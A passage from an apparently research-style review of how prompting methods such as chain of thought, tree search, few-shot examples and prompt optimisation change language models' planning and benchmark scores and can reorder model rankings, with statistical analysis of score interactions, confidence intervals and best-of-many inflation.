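Removing the discussion of the chosen move from the chain of thought often changes the model's decision, so the chain matters. Restoring the first step of that discussion reverses nearly all of this effect, and restoring the rest adds very little. However, a paragraph counted as immediate analysis could still reflect lookahead, because a model may look several moves ahead and then write that the candidate move looks strong.

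Both studies found something like a search in the chains, but they differ in what they can show about its use. Much of this difference may come from the task. In four-in-a-row, the model outputs only the first move, which need not depend on anything it wrote about later moves. In a mathematics or planning problem, the later steps are part of the answer, so a model that reaches a dead end at step five has to change something.

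Even so, a valid 200-step plan does not prove that a model searched deeply, since dismantling every tower and rebuilding it takes hardly any lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini did much worse in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but never pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Miconic fits this pattern less well, because running a lift is simple and Gemini still trailed the planners. However, some Miconic plans are over 1,000 steps long, so length alone may have been the obstacle.

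### Examples, votes and longer thinking

In the developer's report on DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues write that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. They recommend that users describe the problem directly, state the output format and give no examples. They include no figures with this advice, so the size of the loss is unknown.

One likely cause is that the examples don't match the model's training. R1-Zero's training template contained a question but no solved problems. Guo and colleagues trained it without human-written solutions because, they argue, these often omit reflection and checking. A few solutions in the prompt that leave out these steps could shift the model back towards the shorter style it had before that training.

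Examples can also lower the scores of models that were not trained to reason. Xiang and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study of competitive programming in which examples lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 20.3%, and the score of the 8B version from 10.5% to 8.5%. On mathematics, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly taught them to present their answers in the expected form. Cheng and colleagues first had to correct an evaluation problem that made zero-shot scores on GSM8K look much too low, so some of the benefit that people credited to examples may have come from a grading error.

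In their planning evaluation, Corrêa and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 two solved examples, against its developer's advice. The model solved 157 tasks and might have solved more without the examples, though they also showed it how to write a plan in PDDL. A run with a description of the format and no examples would show whether the examples lowered its score.

The other older methods use more computation, but a reasoning model might make better use of it in one long chain. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) tested three small reasoning models on AIME problems. If a model tried to stop thinking before it had used its budget, the program inserted "Wait" to keep it going. The results below show how many problems were solved when each method had 24,000 thinking tokens per problem. They combine 30 problems from 2024 and 15 from 2025,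 the set sizes that match the paper's percentages.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 29 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Vote over three chains | 28 | 28 | 18 |
| One round of reflection | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| Three chains, then a call to combine them | 35 | 29 | 17 |
| Five chains, then a call to combine them | 29 | 26 | 21 |

At this budget, the figures from Iacobacci and colleagues don't support their conclusion that self-consistency and reflection make better use of tokens than a longer chain. Across the three models, voting solved two more problems than the single chain and reflection solved two fewer. Combining three chains with an extra call solved nine more, but six of those came from one model. With 45 problems, a score can easily move by three in either direction by chance.

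Switching thinking on had a much larger effect. Qwen3-8B solved 10 of the 45 problems with thinking off, 12 with a vote over five such answers, and 21 with a single chain on a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens. The budget excludes the tokens of the answer itself, which the runs without thinking also used.

Another of their tests shows that 30 problems are too few to establish much. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B solved 7 of the 30 problems from 2024. When another call to the model judged each answer and allowed a second attempt if the answer looked wrong, it solved 13. Even with a perfect judge and one independent retry, the expected score is only about 12, since 1 − (1 − 0.233)² = 41%. Models have a poor record of rejecting their own wrong answers, so chance probably raised the score.

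Majority voting can still improve the results of a strong reasoning model. Self-consistency, which votes over the answers from many sampled chains, raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%, but it required generating many long chains instead of one. In results from DeepSeek that Xiang and colleagues reproduce, R1 improved more per token by thinking longer than by voting, though voting over many samples caught up at high token budgets.

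Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld results for tree search are consistent with the budget tests. Their search solved few problems unless the model reasoned before each reply, so most of its success came from that reasoning.

### Every move, or a program

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. The researchers tested each size 25 times with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left.

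The prompt required the complete list of moves, and n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that this tests output length more than reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000, which is over the limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

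The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stop early by choice, quoting one model's output that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The Apple researchers replied in a revised version of their paper that the lists go wrong long before they end. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, after about 100 of 1,023. Choosing to shorten the list doesn't explain these illegal moves.

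Simple slips don't explain the results well either. An error about every 40 moves would spoil more than half of all 31-move solutions, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. It also made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with ten. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, which removes random token choices, and it still collapsed, even a little earlier. That rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can also make mistakes when it always picks its most probable token.

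In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried a form of answer between the two, having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves per prompt, with each prompt starting from the position the last one reached. Although each answer was short, the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

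| Answer required | Models | Result on the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All moves in one list | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Accuracy collapses from seven or eight disks |
| A few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fails at around eight disks |
| A program that prints the moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 | Nearly always correct with 15 disks |

Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes thus depends on which answer it has to give, a list of moves or a program. The Apple researchers reject the program as a test because the solution is famous and the models have probably seen it many times. That is a good reason not to treat the program as evidence of planning, but it applies to the list as well, since a model that remembers the algorithm only has to carry it out. Neither version of the puzzle provides much evidence about whether a model can find a plan for itself.

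A more obvious fault was that the original study counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The revised version drops those cases and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

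Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It had little trouble with three pairs, so the earlier failure was specific to certain models. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, and repeating this takes everyone across in 197 trips without separating a pair. The hardest cases for Gemini were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a collapse at a certain length can't by itself show that a model has reached the limit of its planning.

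The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is hard to find, but the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions could use tokens looking for a shorter plan after finding one that would pass. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a valid plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks with every action written out.

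## Why can the ranking of models change with the prompting method?

The ranking of models changes only when a prompt helps some of them more than others. Statisticians separate that effect from the others by writing each score as a sum:

S(M, E) = m + a(M) + b(E) + c(M, E)

Here m is the average of all the scores. The model effect, a(M), is how far model M's average lies above or below m, and the method effect, b(E), is the same for method E. The interaction, c(M, E), is how far model M's score with method E lies above or below m + a(M) + b(E).

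When models A and B take a test under the same method, m and b(E) cancel out of the gap between them:

S(A, E) − S(B, E) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, E) − c(B, E)]

The difference between the model effects of A and B is the same for every method. Their order can therefore flip only if the difference between their interactions is larger in size and opposite in sign.

With two models and two methods, each effect is a single number that is added in one case and subtracted in the other. If a is the model effect and c is the interaction between model and method, the gap between the models is 2(a + c) with one method and 2(a − c) with the other. The ranking therefore flips when c is larger than a in absolute value. The figures below are in percentage points and come from three tests described in earlier sections.

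| Test | Models | Methods | a | b | c | Does the order flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | Chain, tree | 14.0 | 21.5 | 13.5 | No |
| Blocksworld towers | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Zero-shot, stacking prompt | 0.9 | 19.2 | 8.5 | Yes |
| AlfWorld | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Actions only, ReAct | 0.8 | 7.5 | 14.2 | Yes |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 is far better on average, and the interaction between model and prompting method is too small to change the ranking. In the other two tests, the models are about equal on average, so the interaction determines which one ranks first.

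### A lead that grows or shrinks

Yao and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on two of their original tasks. GPT-4 led with every method, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Direct | 7.3% | 6% | 1.3 |
| Game of 24 | Chain of thought | 4.0% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Game of 24 | Tree of thoughts | 74% | 19% | 55 |
| Creative writing (1 to 10) | Direct | 6.19 | 4.47 | 1.72 |
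| Creative writing (1 to 10) | Chain of thought | 6.93 | 5.16 | 1.77 |
| Creative writing (1 to 10) | Tree of thoughts | 7.56 | 6.62 | 0.94 |

Tests that used only chains would make the two models look about equally bad at the Game of 24, because both nearly always failed. In the three-step toy puzzle used earlier to compare chains and trees, the gap between a model that gets 40% of its steps right and one that gets 20% right is 5 points with a single chain and 48 points with a tree. For models that get 80% and 60% right, the gap is 29 points with a chain and 3 with a tree. The same search can therefore widen the gap between two weak models and narrow it between two strong ones without changing their underlying ability.

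On the writing task, by contrast, Tree-of-Thoughts prompting helped GPT-3.5 more than twice as much as it helped GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4's passages were already closer to the top of the scale.

The Game of 24 comparison has a small flaw. The prompt that asks for next steps contained one solved example for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5, because the researchers had to change it to make the search work with the weaker model. The extra examples should have helped GPT-3.5, so an identical prompt would probably have produced a wider gap.

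Whether the gap between two models changes can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose two models score 10% and 20% with one method, and 50% and 69% with another. The gap grows from 10 points to 19, but the stronger model's odds of success are about 2.25 times the weaker one's in both cases. In the Game of 24, the gap widens on both measures, with the odds ratio rising from about 1.3 to 12. Converting percentages to odds never changes which model is ahead, so a change in ranking doesn't depend on the measure.

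### Different methods for different models

GPT-4 solved more of the puzzles than GPT-3.5 with both chains and trees, so their ranking did not change with the method. GPT-3.5 comes out ahead only if its score with a tree (19%) is compared with GPT-4's score with a chain (4%), which is unfair because both the model and the method differ. With a chain, GPT-3.5 solved 3%, one point below GPT-4. Switching to a tree raised its score by 16 points but used far more computation.

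Yao and colleagues make a similar comparison on the writing task, where GPT-3.5 with tree search (6.62) outscored GPT-4 with a direct prompt (6.19). They use this result to argue that tree search could work well with weaker models. That is a reasonable inference about the method, but the scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models, because the two were prompted differently.

### A reversal on block towers

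Stechly and colleagues gave three models the same seven prompts on the 261 table-to-stack problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| General examples | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking examples | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
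| Stacking prompt | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

GPT-4 came last of the three with the zero-shot prompt and first with the stacking prompt. To check whether luck could explain this, treat each score as a share p of 261 problems, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/261):

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 19.1 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 1.9 | 3.8 ± 1.2 |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6 ± 3.0 | 24.5 ± 2.7 | 59.3 ± 3.0 |

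GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-4 by 15.3 points (standard error 2.7) with zero-shot prompting, but GPT-4 led by 18.7 points (standard error 4.3) with the stacking prompt. Each lead is more than four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either. The standard error of each lead is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, a formula that assumes independent samples. The models faced the same problems and probably tended to fail on the same tall towers, which would make the true standard errors somewhat smaller.

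GPT-4 leads only with the two prompts that spell out which block to move next. It scored 55 points higher with the stacking prompt than with the zero-shot prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo gained 22 points and Claude 3 Opus 15. GPT-4 may have been the best of the three at carrying out a written procedure and the worst at finding one, or at using one unprompted. If so, the zero-shot and stacking prompts test different skills, and neither ranking is wrong. Alternatively, the translation from English into PDDL may have worked better for some models' ways of writing a plan than for others.

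On AlfWorld, adding thoughts to the examples took GPT-4 from well ahead of Claude 3 Opus to well behind it, and both gaps were at least three standard errors. GPT-4 therefore did not always benefit more from elaborate prompts.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

Few evaluators would choose between a bare question and a hand-written algorithm. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested more ordinary choices on newer models. They started from HELM, a framework for running many models through the same benchmarks, which usually gives every model one fixed prompt. They compared its zero-shot prompt with four alternatives built in DSPy, a tool for constructing and optimising prompts:

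- Zero-Shot Predict puts HELM's instruction into DSPy's template.
- Zero-Shot CoT also asks for reasoning steps.
- BFRS asks for steps and adds up to three solved examples, which it picks by random search.
- MIPROv2 asks for steps and searches for a good combination of examples and instruction.

The seven benchmarks cover general and scientific knowledge, school mathematics and medicine. None tests planning, and most need only a short answer.

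When the researchers replaced HELM's prompt with the best of the five for each model, the ranking of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. They single out the following swaps, shown with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Model | HELM's prompt | The model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions) | o3 Mini | 77.1 ± 3.1 | 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 ± 2.7 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
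| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 84.2 ± 2.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 90.7 ± 1.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini | 34.0 ± 2.9 | 34.7 ± 3.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |

A reversal is established only if one model is clearly ahead before the prompt change and the other is clearly ahead after it. None of the three swaps meets that standard. On MMLU-Pro, the models' intervals overlap under both prompts. On GSM8K, they overlap under HELM's prompt, so Gemini's lead there may have been due to chance, but they don't overlap under the best prompts, where GPT-4o leads. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini's clear lead of 13 points shrank to a tie.

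A prompt can help some models more than others. On the medical calculations, for example, asking for steps raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 14 points and o3 Mini's by 0.2. As a reasoning model, o3 Mini works through the steps anyway, while Claude, run without its reasoning mode, had to answer HELM's prompt directly. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the best prompt added 2.3 points to o3 Mini's score and 4.8 to 12.6 points to the other models' scores.

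On GSM8K, DSPy's template alone was enough to swap the two models, even without a request for reasoning. It lowered Gemini's score from 84.0% to 77.3% and raised GPT-4o's from 81.1% to 84.6%.

Comparing models at their best prompts can again mean comparing them under different methods. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini did best with Zero-Shot Predict and Claude with MIPROv2. Claude's lead there doesn't depend on this difference, since it also leads by 3.5 points when both models get Zero-Shot CoT. But luck tends to inflate the highest of five noisy scores, and Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompt using the same questions on which they report its score.

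Their results contain one reversal in which each model led clearly with one of the prompts, though they don't discuss it. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B beat the much smaller Qwen3 4B by 64.7% to 44.9% with HELM's prompt, but lost by 56.5% to 68.6% with prompts from the optimiser MIPROv2. Neither pair of intervals overlaps. However, MIPROv2 is meant to have at least 200 examples, and for this benchmark it had 35 for training and 35 for validation. Llama scored eight points lower with the prompt it found than with HELM's. With GEPA, another prompt optimiser, Llama was ahead again by 63.4% to 55.1%. The reversal is real for those prompts, but it probably reflects a failed prompt search more than any difference between the two models.

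Qwen3 4B also appears in an unequal comparison. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, it scored 65.4% with Zero-Shot Predict and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Aali and colleagues note that the higher score slightly exceeds DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 had no optimised prompt, so the comparison doesn't establish that Qwen3 4B is better, though it does show that an optimised prompt can make a small model look competitive.

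The ranking of models is much steadier on the overall average than on single benchmarks. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the order is o3 Mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen with all five prompting methods. The gaps between models still change a good deal, and Qwen's distance from the top shrinks from 23 points to 13.

### Evidence that prompts matter less

Researchers at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, found even smaller effects. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for choosing language models for German public administration. To test whether their rankings depended on the prompt, the researchers had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic instruction, the benchmark's usual prompt, and a detailed request for a four-section summary. Each model's overall score averages three measures of quality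 and ranges from 0 to 1.

For the median model, the highest and lowest scores across the three prompts differed by 0.034. The best and worst models differed by 0.242, so the effect of the prompt was about 14% of the spread between models. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average here was 0.683. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so on average about 17 pairs changed order between one prompt and another.

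Some models moved by as many as seven places when the prompt changed. The 15 models' scores span 0.242, so neighbours in the ranking are on average only 0.017 apart, and a change of prompt could move a score by twice that much. Much of this movement was a general effect of the prompting method, as the average score rose from 0.673 with the generic prompt to 0.694 with the detailed one. A rise shared equally by all the models doesn't change their ranking, but the remaining differences were enough to reorder models in the middle, where scores were close together. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that broad tiers of models are stable but exact positions are not.

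The same ratio can be calculated for the other two studies. The typical change is the median across models of the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores. The typical spread is the difference between the best and worst models' scores, averaged over prompts.

| Study | Task | Typical change between prompts | Typical spread between models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalerci and colleagues | Summaries | 0.034 | 0.242 | 14% |
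| Aali and colleagues | Average of seven benchmarks | 5.6 points | 17.2 points | 33% |
| Stechly and colleagues | Block towers | 32.5 points | 15.8 points | 206% |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because testing more prompts tends to raise them and testing more models tends to lower them. If scores were normally distributed, these effects would account for a factor of about three between the summaries and the block towers, but the actual ratios differ by a factor of about 15.

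The content of the prompts seems a better explanation. The three summary prompts differ in how closely they describe the desired text, but none asks for reasoning or supplies a procedure. The models also ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest and weakest are easy to tell apart. MÖVE is therefore good evidence that rewording a request seldom changes which models are broadly better, but it doesn't test the larger change from a direct prompt to chain-of-thought or tree-of-thoughts prompting.

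Dalerci and colleagues consider summarisation a cautious choice for this test because it gives a model the most freedom in how to respond. But planning tests are scored more harshly, since a plan with one illegal move usually gets no credit, while a summary that leaves out one point loses only a little.

### Rankings with error bars

A ranking can look precise even when the scores behind it are not. Dalerci and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for all 39 models in their benchmark and compared the 38 pairs of neighbours in each ranking. The intervals were separate for only seven pairs in summarisation, two in question answering and one in topic extraction. In question answering, the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ in performance, so this is a strict test, but most of the differences in rank between neighbours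 clearly mean very little.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, work out confidence intervals for the ranks themselves. Their data are people's choices between two chatbot answers, and "prompt" here means the user's question and not an elicitation method. They describe a question by a list of features x and give each model i a utility that depends on it:

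θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + x·βᵢ

P(people prefer j to i) = e^θⱼ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The constant β₀ᵢ resembles a model effect, and x·βᵢ resembles an interaction. No term corresponds to the method effect, because anything that all the models share cancels out when two of them are compared.

To get from utilities to ranks, the researchers calculate intervals for the differences between models, wide enough to hold for all the pairs at once. If the interval for a pair excludes zero, the order of that pair is resolved. Suppose that among M models, n⁻ are clearly better than model j and n⁺ are clearly worse. Then

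n⁻ + 1 ≤ rank of j ≤ M − n⁺

Many ranks remained uncertain even with about 140,000 human comparisons of ten models. For questions tagged as mathematics, Qwen-Max had the highest estimated utility, but its rank could be from 1 to 7. A few ranks were more precise. Grok-4 was clearly first on questions tagged for specificity, and between sixth and tenth on those tagged as problem solving.

Ranks can be reported the same way for the block towers, with the prompting method in place of the question's features. The table below uses a simpler calculation than that of Avelar Menendez and colleagues, in which a pair of models is resolved if their scores differ by more than 2.4 standard errors. For each prompt, this threshold keeps the chance of any false result among the three pairs at about 5%.

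| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| General examples | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Progression proof | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Universal algorithm | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Stacking examples | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Stacking prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Only two of the seven prompts give a complete ranking of the models. GPT-4 still moves from last place to first, but Claude 3 Opus is never clearly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, because its lead with the general examples is less than one standard error.

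Choosing the best prompt for each model adds uncertainty, because the top prompt can change with the sample of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on repeated samples. With the small model Phi-3-mini and 200 GSM8K questions per sample, rankings from different samples agreed closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts came first across the five samples. With Mistral 7B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a different prompt came first in each of the five samples.

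Du and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by its average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies. With a Qwen model on GSM8K, this raised accuracy on a held-out sample from 22.8% to 31.2% when the samples had 50 questions, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% when they had 100.

### Two planning abilities

The interaction in the formula is only what the other terms leave unexplained. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the interaction may arise because planning tests draw on two separate abilities.

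They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With a single ability, a prompt that raises θ by the same amount for every model can't change their order. The version that best fitted the researchers' data has two abilities and multiplies the probabilities:

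p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

A model needs both abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other, so raising one ability equally in two models can reverse their ranking. In this invented example, a better prompt adds 2 to the first ability of both models and doesn't change the second.

| | First factor | Second factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 27% |
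| Model B, old prompt | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Model A, new prompt | 0.76 | 0.90 | 68% |
| Model B, new prompt | 0.97 | 0.50 | 48% |

The new prompt improves the first ability, which had limited Model A's performance. Model B was already strong in that ability and had little left to gain.

Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as which actions are possible now or what a state looks like after an action. The models answered either directly, with both a chain of thought and thinking mode switched on, or inside OpenCode, an open-source agent program.

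The researchers distinguish two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning means determining whether an action is legal and what it changes. Structural enumeration means identifying which facts and actions a planner can ever reach from the starting state, and which facts must come true in every valid plan. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with chains of thought, but structural enumeration hardly improved with either.

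The statistical evidence for two abilities is decent but not overwhelming. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for the single-ability version, and did better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. An experiment also supports the two-ability version. Giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts reachable in a problem raised its accuracy on questions about reachability from 57% to 70%, and only its estimated structural ability went up.

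Some of the apparent lack of progress in structural enumeration may be a floor effect. Accuracy on the hardest task, naming an action that can never become possible, was about 3%, so differences between models or methods would be hard to detect. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in the leading commercial systems.

Prompts aimed at the weaker ability did not help the models equally. Huang and colleagues wrote a chain-of-thought prompt with explicit instructions to reason about reachable and necessary facts. On the structural tasks, it raised scores for most of the Qwen models and lowered them for all three Gemma models. It raised the smaller Granite model's score by 7.2 points and lowered the larger one's by 2.3.

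The agent program, OpenCode, did not favour the structural tasks either. It let each model keep files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. In a tree of thoughts, an outside program keeps these records, but here the model had to maintain them itself. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when it answered directly, 62.0% with a chain of thought and 53.6% with OpenCode. For seven of the eight models with a working set-up, OpenCode was no better than a chain of thought. The study leaves out the OpenCode runs of the other three models, so a ranking under that method would have to drop those models or count their runs as failures.

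A fixed limit on reasoning tokens can also affect two models very differently. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B both scored 93.1% at finding the first invalid step in a plan. When they had to write a program to find it, Qwen scored 55.4% and Gemma 28.5%. Across all the tasks, Gemma reached the limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in 51% of its attempts to write a program, compared with 2.9% for Qwen. With a higher limit, Gemma might have closed part of the gap.

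## How should an evaluation choose and report its prompting method?

A higher token limit might have helped Gemma, but whether the evaluator should have raised it depends on what the score is for. An office buying a model wants to know how it performs when staff ask in their own words, within limits the office will pay for. A customer choosing between two models wants to compare them at the same cost. A safety tester wants to know the most a model could do if someone skilled tried hard, so a run that stopped at the limit is of little use.

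In safety testing, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model solves half of a set of attack-planning tasks. The model solves 20% with a direct prompt and 60% inside a well-built program. A tester who tries only the direct prompt will report that the model is below the threshold and can't detect the mistake from that score alone. An overestimate would instead lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

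*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to always grade every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their goal, because a model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are weak evidence of what it can do.

### Four policies

With S(M, E) again for the share of problems that model M solves under method E, an evaluator can report four different things:

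| Policy | What the evaluator reports for model M | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt, E₀ | S(M, E₀) | Ordinary use, if E₀ resembles it |
| Several prompts, averaged | Σ w(E) × S(M, E), with weights that add up to 1 | Ordinary use by people who ask in different ways |
| Best method for each model | The largest S(M, E) | The most the model can do |
| Performance against budget | S(M, E) at each of several budgets | Which model is better at a given cost |

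The first three can give very different pictures of the same data. These are the scores of two models on MMLU-Pro, calculated from the five prompts that Aali and colleagues tested:

| Policy | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Llama's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.7% | 44.9% | 19.8 points |
| Average of five prompts | 64.2% | 58.0% | 6.2 points |
| Best of five prompts | 68.5% | 68.6% | −0.1 points |

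A fixed prompt takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and prevents the evaluator from tuning the test to favour one model. But it may suit some models better than others, even because of trivial details such as formatting. Apollo Research cites 2023 work by Sclar and others in which small changes to the format of few-shot prompts moved some open models' scores by up to 76 points. That figure is extreme and comes from old models, but it shows how much a score can depend on an arbitrary choice of format.

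Some fixed prompts are also much better than others. Aali and colleagues' scores, averaged over all their models and benchmarks, were 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% with a plain request for reasoning steps and 66.3% with the prompts that optimisers found. An evaluator who can use only one prompt would therefore lose little on average by asking for reasoning steps instead of running an optimiser.

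Averaging over prompts makes a score depend less on the wording of any one prompt, but the average can be far from the score on every prompt. GPT-4 averaged 20% over the seven block-tower prompts, but scored below 9% with five of them and above 51% with the other two. An average is more useful if it weights each prompt by how often people ask in that way, and if the evaluator also publishes the separate scores.

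Choosing the best prompting method for each model comes closest to measuring what the models can do. It is also the easiest policy to abuse, since a developer can spend weeks on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. The methods may also differ greatly in computation, as when one model's best method is a tree search that uses a hundred times as much as another model's single chain. A fair comparison needs equal effort on each model's prompts and the same limit on computation.

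Plotting performance against budget shows how much budget each score required. Wang and colleagues argue that a method should count as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget, a standard that several elaborate methods failed to meet. The plot also shows where the ranking changes. In Pendurkar and Sharon's tests, the search setting that led after five seconds was behind after 20. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last point is only a lower bound on what the method can achieve.

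The drawback is that the evaluator has to run the test at several budgets for each model and method. Testing only the highest setting may miss a model's best result. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety. The card had first stated that Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at "max" reasoning effort, but it had done best at "high".

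### How trying five methods inflates a score

Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. Take a test with 100 problems and five methods, each of which would solve exactly half of all such problems in the long run. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of five scores lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

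expected best score = 50 + 1.16 × 5 ≈ 56%

An evaluator who reports only the best method will therefore overstate the model's accuracy by about six points on average, although no method is better than any other. The inflation grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the number of problems:

| Equally good methods tried | Best score, 100 problems | Best score, 400 problems | Best score, 1,000 problems |
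|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 53.0% |

Trying more prompting methods on one model than on another is enough to make it look better. If a developer reports the best of five methods for its own model but tries only one on an equally good rival, its own model will score higher about five times in six.

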